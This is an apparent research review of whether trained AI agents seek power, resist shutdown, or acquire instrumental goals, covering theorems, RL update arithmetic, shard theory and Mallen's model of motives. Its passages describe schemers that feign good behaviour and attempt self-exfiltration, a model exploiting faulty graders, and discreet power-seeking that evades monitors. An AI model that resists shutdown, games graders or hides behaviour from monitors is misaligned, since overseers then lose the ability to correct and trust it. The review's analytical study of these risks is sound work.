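Trained agents are seldom optimal, but the counting argument does not require optimality, as Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any procedure that takes some setting and produces a choice. The setting could be a utility function or the reward function that a developer feeds into a training algorithm. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting can redirect its choice from the first set to the second. Suppose that every setting that leads to shutdown has *n* rearrangements that lead to survival, and that no two settings share any of these. Then each orbit contains at least *n* times as many settings that lead to survival as to shutdown.

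The theorem covers even procedures that have nothing like a goal. One example is a procedure that reads a number from one to six and sends Pac-Man into the ghost if the number is one, and to safety otherwise. This procedure is retargetable, while one that always sends Pac-Man into the ghost is not. Because the theorem applies to procedures like this, it cannot depend on any fact about motivation. It describes how many settings lead to each result.

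The prediction again depends on whether settings assign values to actions or to what the player later sees. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player opens with one of five actions. Suppose that all of them except climbing down the ladder are fatal. If settings assign values to actions, most lead to the player's death, because four of the five actions are fatal. If they assign values to the screens that the player could see later, most lead the player down the ladder, because nearly all of those screens lie beyond it. Turner and Tadepalli point this out, and regard retargetability over actions as less worrying but also less useful in practice.

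Turner and Tadepalli then apply the idea to training. DQN, an RL method published in 2015, explores too poorly to produce a policy that leaves the game's first room, whatever the reward function. Go-Explore, a later method, explores far better, and a developer could probably direct its policies to many parts of the level by changing the reward. They speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, because a method that can train an agent for only one task isn't very useful. From this they infer that sufficiently advanced training will produce power-seeking policies "for most settings of the reward function". But developers choose a reward function for a purpose, not at random from an orbit, and adjust it when they dislike the results.

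Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider how training rules out many goals. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end of the level both fit that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation.

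Krakovna and Kramar place the trained agent in a situation that it has never met, where one action shuts it down and the others do not. Their proof runs as follows:

1. None of the states that the agent can now reach occurred in training. Rearranging the rewards of these states therefore leaves its behaviour in training optimal, and every rearranged goal is still compatible.
2. Shutdown pays its reward only once, while the agent can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly by returning to them. With γ = 0.9, staying permanently in one state is worth ten times a single visit.
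3. If a compatible goal makes shutdown optimal, shutdown must therefore have a higher reward than any of these repeatable states.
4. Exchange the reward of shutdown with that of a repeatable state. The agent can now collect the higher reward again and again, so it should avoid shutdown.
5. With *n* repeatable states there are *n* such exchanges, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

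With three repeatable states, the figure is again 3/4. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal picked at random from the compatible set. They also assume finite numbers of states and actions, no negative rewards, a high discount rate, and a new situation so different that the agent cannot return to any state it knew in training. Ruling out negative rewards is important because an agent that expects only losses has a reason to welcome shutdown.

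Clark comments that this result replaces one idealisation, optimality, with another, compatibility with training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the assumption that the agent's goal is a random pick from everything compatible with training. This assumption implies that an agent which has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes has learned nothing about whether to steal an unattended albino snake, if no albino snake appeared in its training. Today's models generalise much better than that. CoinRun itself counts against the assumption. The agent ran to the end of the level, one of the two goals an observer would have guessed, whereas a random pick would almost never have produced either.

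Turner has come to a similar view. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he still predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. A year later, discussing Krakovna and Kramar's result, he argued that real networks do not learn goals in the way it assumes. His example was a network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay near the top right corner. In new mazes, it tended both to head for that corner and to look for cheese. This behavior is expected if policies become drawn to whatever accompanied reward, but not under most of the goals that fit the training. He said he regretted "each of the thousands of hours" he had spent on the power-seeking work, and sometimes imagined retracting one or both papers.

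Turner regards the focus on optimal policies as misleading, but he has not disowned the mathematics and thinks the work on retargetability has some chance of applying to realistic training. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) extends the criticism to prominent counting arguments about deceptive AI.

Krakovna replied in the same discussion that a policy that pursued whatever correlated with reward would probably still seek power to some degree, because power correlates strongly with reward. This may be right, but it is a claim about what happens in training and does not rely on counting compatible goals.

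### Results that do not count states

Some theorems reach similar conclusions without comparing numbers of states. The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers a single agent with fixed preferences. The agent can press a shutdown button, prevent someone else from pressing it, or leave it alone. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are orderly (for instance, if it prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, it prefers *a* to *c*), that it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and that it does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed will reliably prevent the button from being pressed.

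Thorstad objects that people usually *ask* an agent to shut down, and that the request matters. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when told to. A request from a worried human is also evidence that carrying on would do harm. An agent that gives weight to such evidence, or to people's wishes, could prefer to stop when somebody objects, even if it would otherwise prefer to keep running. Whether it does depends on its goals, so Thornley's theorem also yields no predictions without a premise about those goals.

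Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much can be predicted without such a premise. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree and describes each position by the lotteries (assignments of probabilities to final outcomes) it offers. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random, subject to three fairly weak conditions: swapping the utilities of two outcomes never changes a function's probability, no kind of function is ruled out in advance, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not assume that the agent's utilities for different outcomes are independent.

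He distinguishes three grades of convergence. Suppose the agent must choose between two positions, and some scale ranks one above the other. The scale is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each must hold for every distribution of utility functions that meets the conditions. Tarsney then proves which grade is right for four ways of having more power:

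| How the stronger position compares with the weaker | Highest grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| It offers all the same lotteries and allows a small improvement on each in every direction | Absolute |
| It does what the first row describes, but only after some outcomes trade labels | Weak |
| It does what the second row describes, but only after some outcomes trade labels | Strict |

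The relabelling in the last two rows resembles the swaps of Turner and colleagues, and it gives weaker results. The first two rows need no relabelling, and they support several of the familiar convergent goals. An agent that survives can do nothing, which, with a little idealisation, leads to the same outcomes as being dead. Survival therefore gives it every outcome that death would, and usually more, however many states are counted after death. An agent can also ignore free information, so having it never removes an option. Money, energy or computing power can come close to fitting the second row if they improve the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is.

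Gallow found no general bias towards survival or resources. Tarsney derives both biases for cases where the agent gives up nothing to survive or gain resources, but concedes that such cases are rare because nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities. The results also have some bearing on choices where the agent must give something up, since an agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is better in the sense of the second row.

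When each of two positions offers something the other lacks, it may be impossible to say which gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the remaining nine become equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, because it can rule out the outcome it dislikes. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. Tarsney uses pairs like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions is even weakly convergent. Knowing which position gives an agent more power requires knowing something about what the agent wants, such as whether it is easy or hard to please.

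The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximises expected utility, nothing can be better. Because expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of such power than of agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from it and pursuing power is risky and requires giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

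An agent can have even absolute power without taking power from anyone else. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, then each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents become rivals when they want different things and aren't willing to defer, and Tarsney leaves open when an agent would gain by disempowering others. He also stresses that he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random.

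### Random rewards and a single training process

Training an actual agent doesn't resemble a uniform draw from an orbit or Gallow's draw of desires, because it starts from one particular network and stops long before the policy is optimal. However, the formula for power works with any distribution of reward functions, and an agent that trains on many tasks does encounter one, namely the mix of tasks its developers chose. If *D* is that mix, a state with high power is one from which an agent could score well on many of the training tasks. This is the closest these theorems come to the claim that training often strengthens widely useful means.

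The formula still measures the best score any policy could achieve, while training responds to the score the current policy achieves. Suppose a coding model trains equally on ten kinds of task. An ideal policy could use a second machine to gain 5 points in eight of them, an average gain of 4 across all ten. The current model can use the machine in only one kind, for an average gain of 0.5, and getting access takes time, which lowers the score by 1 point in every task. The second machine adds a lot of power as the formula measures it, but training will discourage the model from seeking it, except perhaps in the one kind of task where it helps, if the model can recognise that kind. Once the model can use the machine in three kinds of task, the average gain is 1.5 points, more than the 1 point lost, and training begins to favour a general habit of getting access.

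Greater skill can bring a trained policy closer to what the theorems describe, as Turner and Tadepalli expected, but only for instrumental behavior that affects its score in training. Resisting shutdown, the main subject of the theorems, affects that score only if somebody tries to switch the agent off during training.

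## How reward strengthens a useful intermediate step

By about 2016, writers on AI alignment had described how a system could learn to gather resources without foresight. If programmers give a program more computing power and it starts doing better, training then strengthens whatever behaviour went with the improvement. These writers thought machine learning at the time was still well short of showing convergent behaviour. Ngo and colleagues later made the argument for modern training methods. They add that the link between a goal and reward can be imperfect, because a policy could learn a goal that usually leads to reward, along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where it doesn't.

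The example of computing power works only if the programmers' decision to add power depends on what the program does. If they would have added it anyway, all the program's behaviours do better and none gains an advantage over the others. Training favours a means only if attempts that include it score higher than attempts that leave it out.

### One step, taken or skipped

Suppose that in each episode a policy either takes a certain step, such as stopping at a charger, or skips it. A single adjustable number in the policy, *b*, determines the probability *p* of taking the step. This number is the log-odds, *b* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so it is 0 when *p* is 50%, about 2.2 when *p* is 90%, and about 4.6 when *p* is 99%.

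Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of learning rules called REINFORCE. In the simplest version, the rule changes *b* after each episode by

- η × *R* × (1 − *p*) if the policy took the step
- −η × *R* × *p* if the policy skipped it

Here *R* is the episode's reward, and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that scales every update. A positive reward makes the actions the policy just took more likely.

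Take η = 0.1 and *p* = 10%, and suppose that episodes with the step earn 0.8 on average and episodes without it earn 0.5. An episode with the step then raises *b* by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072 on average, and an episode without it lowers *b* by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005. The policy skips the step nine times out of ten, so the average change is 0.1 × 0.072 − 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0027. With *r*₁ for the average reward when the policy takes the step and *r*₀ for the average when it skips it, the same calculation gives

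*p* × η*r*₁(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) × η*r*₀*p* = η*p*(1 − *p*)Δ, where Δ = *r*₁ − *r*₀

Δ is the step's average realised benefit. *Unbiased Weight Maximization* (Chung, 2023) reaches the same expression by calculating how fast expected reward rises as *b* increases. The rule therefore moves *b*, on average, in the direction that raises expected reward. Williams proved the equivalent result for whole networks.

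The formula can strengthen a step even if the policy doesn't predict what the step is useful for and the step itself brings no reward. Williams also gives a version for longer tasks, where one reward arrives at the end of an episode and the rule credits it to every action in that episode. Useless actions in a successful episode therefore get credit along with the useful ones, and their credit averages out only over many episodes.

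In the factor *p*(1 − *p*), *p* is the probability that the policy takes the action. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) explains that the boost the action gets each time is proportional to 1 − *p*. A rare action therefore gets a large boost when the policy takes it, but the policy seldom does. The product is largest when *p* is 50% and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 100%.

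The formula gives an average, and single updates can be very noisy. Suppose each episode simply succeeds or fails, about half of them succeed, and the rule subtracts the average reward from *R*, as many versions do to reduce noise. If *p* is 50% and the step raises the success rate by 30 percentage points, one episode moves *b* in the right direction 65% of the time. If the step raises the success rate by one point, it does so 50.5% of the time. Chung notes more generally that when two rewards are very close, the direction of an update is almost random and learning takes many updates. An agent may therefore be slow to learn a means that helps a little in every task.

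RL on language models follows the same pattern. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes most of it as close to supervised learning, except that the model generates the outputs it learns from. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues show a language model learning a step that earns no reward by itself. They first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to begin its answers to multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. Afterwards, the model used each name about half the time.

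Barzdukas and colleagues then ran RL on questions labelled A and rewarded only correct answers. The name itself wasn't scored, but opening as Alice led to correct answers, and the model came to do so almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. When the researchers trained on B instead, the model learned to open as Bob. The experiment is good evidence that RL strengthens a useful opening move. It doesn't show how easily a model discovers one, because the researchers had built the link between names and answers into the model beforehand.

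### Stored value

Temporal-difference (TD) learning provides a second way for reward to strengthen a means. The system keeps an estimate of each state's value, here meaning the discounted total reward it can expect from that state onward if it goes on behaving as it does now. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′ and receives reward *r*, the system updates its estimate *V*(*s*):

new *V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + α × (*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*))

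The part in brackets is the TD error, the difference between the return the agent now expects and its old estimate. α sets how far each error moves the estimate, and γ is the discount rate. The agent can update its estimate before the episode ends because it uses its estimate for the next state in place of the rewards still to come.

Suppose a warehouse robot goes from the floor to the charger and then makes a delivery, which earns 1 point and ends the episode. The values of both locations start at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

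| After episode | Value of the floor | Value of the charger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Many more | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The agent gets no points for reaching the charger, but the charger gains value after the first delivery because a delivery follows it. The floor gains value one episode later because the charger follows it. In a longer chain, value would spread back to earlier states in the same way.

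Some systems act on these values by choosing whichever action leads to the highest estimate. In others, called actor-critic systems, the values help train a separate policy. If the robot often leaves the floor without charging and then fails to deliver, the floor might have a value of only 0.4. Moving to a charger with a value of 1 then produces a TD error of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. In an actor-critic system, the update strengthens that move before the robot has delivered anything, so reaching a useful state works much like a small reward.

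The system can also overestimate a state's value. Because it uses its own predictions as targets, an error in one estimate can spread to others. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such errors compound especially when rewards are sparse or delayed. Intermediate steps matter most under those same conditions. Stored value matters less for language models trained with methods such as GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts instead of keeping value estimates.

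### Ten tasks

Now suppose a policy trains on ten kinds of task in equal proportion, each update averages over all ten, and a certain step raises reward by 0.3 in every one. With η = 0.1, each update raises *b* by 0.0027 when *p* is 10% and by 0.0075 when *p* is 50%. Adding up these small changes gives the number of updates needed to move from *b*₁ to *b*₂:

(*F*(*b*₂) − *F*(*b*₁)) / (ηΔ), where *F*(*b*) = *e*^*b* − *e*^(−*b*) + 2*b*

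Going from 10% to 90% means raising *b* from −2.2 to 2.2. This increases *F* by about 26.6, which takes roughly 890 updates (26.6 / 0.03).

A trick that gains the same 0.3 in only one of the ten tasks has an average benefit of 0.03 and needs about 8,900 updates. The table also includes two steps that help in some tasks and do harm in others.

| Effect on reward | Average benefit | Updates from 10% to 90% |
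|---|---|---|
| +0.3 in all ten tasks | 0.30 | 890 |
| +0.3 in one task, none in nine | 0.03 | 8,900 |
| +0.3 in seven tasks, −0.5 in three | 0.06 | 4,400 |
| +0.3 in six tasks, −0.5 in four | −0.02 | Never, because the step declines |

These totals depend on how the policy represents its choice. In the version that Barzdukas and colleagues analyse, each option has its own adjustable number. One rises while the other falls, so the log-odds change twice as fast and the number of updates needed drops from 890 to about 440. The ratios between the rows with a positive benefit stay the same.

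The first two rows support step 3 of the argument about learning agents, which is that training strengthens a widely useful means more often than a trick that works in one task. A gain of 3 in that one task could make up for the trick's narrowness, but if rewards run from 0 to 1, the gain can be at most 1, and even then the trick would need about 2,700 updates.

How often the policy takes a step at the start can matter more than how widely the step helps. If the policy initially takes the shared step in only 0.1% of episodes, it needs about 34,000 updates to reach 90%, and nearly all of those updates go into raising the rate from 0.1% to 10%. A narrow trick that starts at 10% would be in regular use long before then. Ngo and colleagues similarly argue that training should eventually remove bad behaviour that lowers reward, but that random exploration is often too slow to find the best strategies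 in a realistic time.

The advantage of breadth also depends on the assumption that one number in the policy governs the step in all ten tasks. If the policy had a separate number for each task, each would get only a tenth of the updates, and the shared step would need 8,900 updates, as many as the trick. A step gains from being useful in many tasks only if what the policy learns in one carries over to the others. *Physics of RL* includes such transfer in its model of reward-seeking, and a footnote extends the discussion to instrumental power-seeking in cases where power-seeking helps in enough of the training. A language model uses the same network for every task, so some transfer is likely, but researchers have to measure how much occurs for any particular step.

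The last row of the table shows why an intermediate step has to help reliably for training to strengthen it. The step gains 0.3 in six tasks out of ten and loses 0.5 in the other four, so its average benefit is (6 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.5)/10 = −0.02. A policy that took the step half the time at first would take it only 10% of the time after about 6,600 updates. With these gains and losses, the step has to help in more than 62.5% of tasks before training favours it. Someone who only counted the tasks in which it helps would wrongly expect training to strengthen it, and the theorems about "most reward functions" rely on the same kind of count.

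A policy that can distinguish the two groups of tasks does better. If it had one number for the six tasks and another for the four, its rate of taking the step would rise from 10% to 90% in the first group after about 1,500 updates and fall in the second. A policy could acquire the narrow exceptions that Ngo and colleagues mention in this way. Its behavior in an eleventh kind of task then depends on which of the ten kinds it treats as similar.

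### Why a learned step stays

As long as a step increases reward, the average update raises its probability, although the increases shrink as the probability nears 100%. With a benefit of 0.3 in all ten tasks, raising the probability from 90% to 99% takes another 3,200 updates, more than three times as many as raising it from 10% to 90%.

Suppose Δ then falls to zero, for example because the robot gets a permanent power supply and the charger lies on its route anyway. The formula gives an average change of zero at every value of *p*, so the step persists. Updates still move *b* a little by chance. If episodes succeed half the time whatever the robot does, and the rule subtracts the average reward, a thousand single-episode updates would typically shift a 99% probability of taking the step by about 0.2 percentage points.

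If the step becomes harmful, training pushes against it, but slowly at first. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the policy takes the step 50% of the time and 0.0099 when it takes it 99% of the time, so at 99% the log-odds of taking the step initially fall about 25 times more slowly. Training can only detect that skipping is better when the policy skips, which at 99% happens once in a hundred episodes. In a batch of 16 attempts, there is an 85% chance that every attempt includes the step, and a method that only compares attempts within the batch then gets no signal about whether skipping is better.

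If a step lowers reward by 0.3 per episode and the agent starts with a 99% probability of taking it, that probability needs about 3,600 updates to fall to 50%, and only 440 more to fall to 10%. From 99.9%, the fall to 50% takes about 34,000 updates. The formula is symmetrical, so if the loss is as large as the earlier benefit, the probability takes as long to fall back to 50% as it took to rise from there. The longer a step was useful, the longer it can persist under continued training after it stops being useful.

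*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated slow unlearning in a game of matching pennies. The learner earns 1 point if its choice of heads or tails matches the opponent's and loses 1 if it doesn't. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails from then on. A policy-gradient learner, which uses the kind of update derived above, comes to favour heads and adapts slowly after the switch because its update for tails is proportional to its probability of playing tails, which is now small.

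Hennes and colleagues measured the learner's regret, which is how much less it scored in total than it would have by always playing the better side. When they added a third action that always forfeits the round, regret grew in proportion to the length of the game. Regret stayed constant for Hedge, an older method that weights each action by the total it would have earned so far. The learner in this game sees what every action would have earned, including tails, so the small factor in the update is enough to slow it down even when no information is missing. In ordinary RL, the learner sees only the result of the action it took, which makes adapting even harder.

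Hennes and colleagues propose removing the extra factor, which requires changing one line of the algorithm. In the yes-or-no case, the log-odds then move by ηΔ per update regardless of *p*, and the probability of a harmful step falls from 99% to 50% in about 150 updates instead of 3,600. Their method also adapted faster than the standard one in small card games, including versions in which the rewards changed during training. How long an agent keeps taking a useless intermediate step therefore depends partly on the algorithm, so a prediction of persistence for one training method may not hold for another.

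When a robot acts directly on stored values and charging stops leading to deliveries, each visit to the charger lowers the charger's stored value. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, a value of 1 falls below 0.5 after seven visits, and the robot switches as soon as another option has a higher estimate. Underestimates last longer, because a robot that wrongly gives a place a low value stays away and never corrects the estimate.

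### Benefits and costs that training misses

Training cannot reinforce a benefit or discourage a harm that never occurs in its episodes. Barzdukas and colleagues illustrate this with a model they built that could keep underperforming through several rounds of training on tasks marked with a year. RL on tasks marked 2025 improved its results on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks fixed its performance on them and had no effect on the 2027 tasks. Because the researchers designed the model to fail this way, the result shows that the pattern is possible but not how common it is.

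Benefits that arrive after an episode ends don't strengthen an action either. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), the update weights each action by the reward that follows it, up to the last step of the episode. Suppose each shift is one episode, and the warehouse robot charges its battery at the end of a shift. The next shift goes better, but the extra reward strengthens the actions taken during that shift, not the earlier charging. Training therefore favours gathering resources for the current task much more than saving them for later tasks. As developers train agents on longer tasks, more kinds of saving and preparation can increase reward before the episode ends.

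Ngo and colleagues point out that a policy could alter the episodes it later trains on by changing something that lasts from one episode to the next, such as what its human supervisors believe. They think existing feedback loops of this kind have small effects, but expect those effects to grow as more capable systems train on real-world tasks.

A penalty changes Δ itself. Suppose a step gains 0.3 points, and a monitor catches it in one episode in five and deducts 2 points. The average penalty is 0.4, so the net benefit is −0.1 and the policy learns to take the step less often. If the policy also tries a discreet version that the monitor catches only one time in twenty, the average penalty is 0.1 and the net benefit is 0.2, so that version becomes more common. Ngo and colleagues warn that punishing visible power-seeking could in this way reward unobserved power-seeking. A better monitor reduces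 the net benefit of the discreet version, but the average penalty has to exceed the benefit for every version the policy is likely to try.

Weight decay, which is often used in training, shrinks a network's adjustable numbers, or weights, slightly at every update. In the one-number policy, a decay of 0.01% per update would halve *b* after about 6,900 updates if nothing counteracted it. If a step no longer increased reward, the probability of taking it would fall from 99% to 91% in that time and continue towards 50%. The effect is harder to predict in a real network, because many weights contribute to each behaviour and other behaviours may depend on the same weights.

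Developers of language models often use a more direct restraint, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually a copy of the model from before RL. In the standard form of this penalty, the average change in *b* becomes

η*p*(1 − *p*) × (Δ − β(*b* − *b*₀))

where *b*₀ is the log-odds of the step in the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The step stops spreading when *b* reaches *b*₀ + Δ/β. For a step that starts at 10% and gains 0.3, a β of 0.1 puts this point at 69%. If the benefit then disappears, the step drifts back towards 10%, so a means that training introduced no longer stays in place for free. With a β of 0.01 the limit is so close to 100% that it hardly matters, and the drift back is much slower.

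The same restraint also preserves habits the model had when RL began, including those it learned by imitating human writing, even if they no longer help. If the model took a step 90% of the time at the start, and the step now reduces reward by 0.3 per episode, then with a β of 0.1 the model would still take it 31% of the time, however long training continued.

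## Which motives training selects

When a coding model in training repairs a program and all the tests pass, it may have wanted the program to work, the tests to pass, or a high score, or it may have wanted to impress its developers so that they would release it. The repair is the same in each case and earns the same reward, and the update strengthens whatever inside the network led to it. The motives lead to different behaviour only in other situations. If a test contains a mistake, for example, a model that wants a working program will point it out, while a model that only wants passing tests will write incorrect code to pass it.

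A model that regularly secures extra computing time could be using it as a means to another goal, valuing it for its own sake, or following a habit. Whether the model continues once the extra time is no longer useful depends on which of these training has produced.

### Drives tied to situations

Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) argues against the common assumption that a capable RL agent will end up wanting reward. It describes reward as a chisel that shapes an agent's thinking without becoming what the agent thinks about. One example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot tidies up, the active parts of its network deal with rubbish, bins and arm movements, so each press strengthens those parts. The robot may later find out what the button does. It could then press the button itself, but that would only make it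 press the button more often in future, and nothing in its training has made it want that.

Turner and Quintin Pope developed the idea into shard theory, which began as an account of how people acquire values. A shard is a part of an agent's decision-making that past rewards built up and certain situations activate. For example, a toddler who has enjoyed juice reaches for it when a cup is in view. As the child learns more, the same shard can prompt plans, such as walking to the kitchen to look for juice. Adults have many shards, and what they do depends on which ones the situation activates and how strong those shards are.

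On this view, a trained AI would have a collection of context-bound drives, and some could be for things that are merely useful. If gathering resources regularly came before reward, training might build a shard for it, and the agent would then value resources directly in situations like those of its training. Under shard theory, it would be ordinary for a means to become an end, but there is much less reason to expect such an end to take over, because the agent's other shards would often oppose it. The maze network that headed both for cheese and for the corner where cheese used to be fits this picture, although it was trained on only one kind of task.

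Turner's argument depends on what the network was computing when it received the reward. The tidying robot never thought about reward, so training had no such thoughts to strengthen. A language model, by contrast, has learned about graders, benchmarks and RL before its own RL begins, and it may well reason about them while it works. If attempts that include such reasoning score better, training will strengthen the reasoning too.

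### The behavioral selection model

Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offers a framework that covers both Turner's view and its main rivals. It treats an AI's decisions as the result of many cognitive patterns, computations inside the AI that affect its actions. Training favours patterns that make the AI behave in ways that get those patterns selected. A pattern's influence is how much it changes the AI's actions. A researcher could in principle measure this by disabling the pattern and recording how much the probabilities of those actions change. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends this vocabulary to alignment researchers, arguing that terms closer to what training changes may lead to better science.

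A motivation, for Mallen, is a pattern that favours actions the AI believes will lead to some result. The result can be as remote as a world full of paperclips or as immediate as a closing bracket after an opening one. To compare motivations, Mallen draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The example is a coding agent whose reward in each episode is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the work. In outline, the arrows run:

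actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

Reward leads to influence in deployment, the period when people put the AI to work, because training updates strengthen the patterns behind rewarded behaviour. A motivation is fit if acting on it increases its influence in deployment. Mallen finds three families of motivation that are as fit as possible in this graph.

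Fitness-seekers want either influence in deployment or something that closely causes it. The most familiar are reward-seekers, but an AI could also care directly about keeping its influence. Developers can tell these two apart with what some call an honest test, in which they credibly offer the AI high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts even though it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while an AI that wants to keep its influence refuses for that reason.

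Schemers want something beyond deployment, such as many paperclips in the long run. They need influence in deployment to get it, so they behave well in training. In practice, pursuing this goal could make them slightly less fit than the graph suggests. For instance, a schemer may try to copy itself out of the company's computers and get caught because the opportunity was a trap.

Kludges are mixtures of narrower drives that together earn the maximum reward. One drive might be for passing tests and another for pleasing the reward model, and some might operate only in certain contexts. Mallen mentions a model at Anthropic that exploited faulty graders in coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary conversation. Shard theory's collection of drives would be a kludge. The disadvantage of a kludge is that none of its drives suits a new environment. If the AI still knows which actions would score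 well there, each update will shift it towards a motive that leads to those actions, such as reward-seeking. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one drive for each may be enough.

The motivations that developers intend are usually missing from all three families. For example, wanting to follow instructions is not maximally fit if ignoring an instruction sometimes gets more reward than following it. That motivation can still end up with a lot of influence, because no real training run continues until behaviour is optimal.

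Several motivations can be equally fit, so predicting which one training produces also requires what Mallen calls implicit priors, meaning everything apart from reward that makes one motivation more likely than another. Pre-training is currently a strong prior. Many current models probably finish RL without having tried some of the exploits that would have raised their scores, so they stay closer to the text they learned from. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, since one general motive could take fewer of the network's parameters than dozens of special drives. Speed favours kludges, because a ready-made habit needs little reasoning, and it favours reward-seekers over schemers, who also have to work out how reward serves their distant goal. The number of possible goals favours schemers, because there are vastly more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward. This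 argument has the same weakness as the counting in the theorems about "most reward functions".

The framework can describe anything an AI does, since one can always posit a drive for exactly the action it took. Mallen regards this flexibility as useful because it puts habits and goals in the same model. It also means that the causal graph makes few predictions on its own. Most disagreement about AI motives is about the priors, and researchers have measured hardly any of them.

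### How a means could become an end

Mallen's priors include the possibility that "the instrumental becomes the terminal". Suppose a schemer wants paperclips and pursues reward only as a means. Training only requires the AI to get reward, so the parts of the network that represent paperclips, and the circumstances in which reward would no longer serve them, don't affect its behaviour and may gradually disappear. The AI would then want reward for its own sake, but behave the same way in training as before.

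Disuse alone would not remove a circuit, because training on reward neither strengthens nor weakens a circuit that never affects reward. Weight decay could remove it, or updates for other tasks could overwrite it. A network short of capacity might also do better on other tasks by reusing the circuit's weights, which is one way simplicity could matter.

A penalty on length can train away a check that is sometimes useful. Suppose a model checks whether a task needs extra computing time before securing it. The check takes 200 tokens, and the developers deduct 0.0001 points per token to discourage rambling, so checking lowers the score by 0.02 points per episode. Suppose also that the check adds half a point whenever the extra time is unnecessary. If that happens in one episode out of twenty, the check adds 0.025 points on average and training keeps it. If it happens in only one out of fifty,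 the check adds 0.01 points on average and training gradually removes it, leaving a model that secures computing time without checking whether the task needs it. With the update rule for a single step and a learning rate of 0.1, this net loss of 0.01 points per episode would take about 27,000 updates to reduce the check from 90% of episodes to 10%.

More training makes some priors less important, as when RL gradually overrides habits from pre-training. Mallen points out that this prior is different. Further training on the same tasks doesn't bring a disused circuit back into use, so the longer training lasts, the more the agent may pursue the means as an end in itself.

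Human experience suggests that repetition is not enough to turn an instrumental goal into a final one. People go to work thousands of times, largely for the pay, yet many stop as soon as a pension or an inheritance makes the pay unnecessary, so working never became a final goal for them. However, they were often reminded why they worked, because they thought about money when they paid the rent, asked for a rise or compared job offers. Work also takes a lot of time and effort, which gave them a constant reason to notice when they no longer needed it. A habit is more likely to outlast its purpose if it takes little time or effort and people rarely think about why they do it. For example, some people keep saving long after they have more than they could spend, and saving takes hardly any time.

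The comparison with jobs is imperfect because people reason explicitly about money and have many other sources of satisfaction, but it suggests that a means is most likely to become an end when it is useful in every training task and pursuing it barely lowers the score. If some tasks make the means useless and penalize pursuing it, the model has to keep checking whether it helps. A developer who wanted a model to treat computing power only as a means could include such tasks in training.

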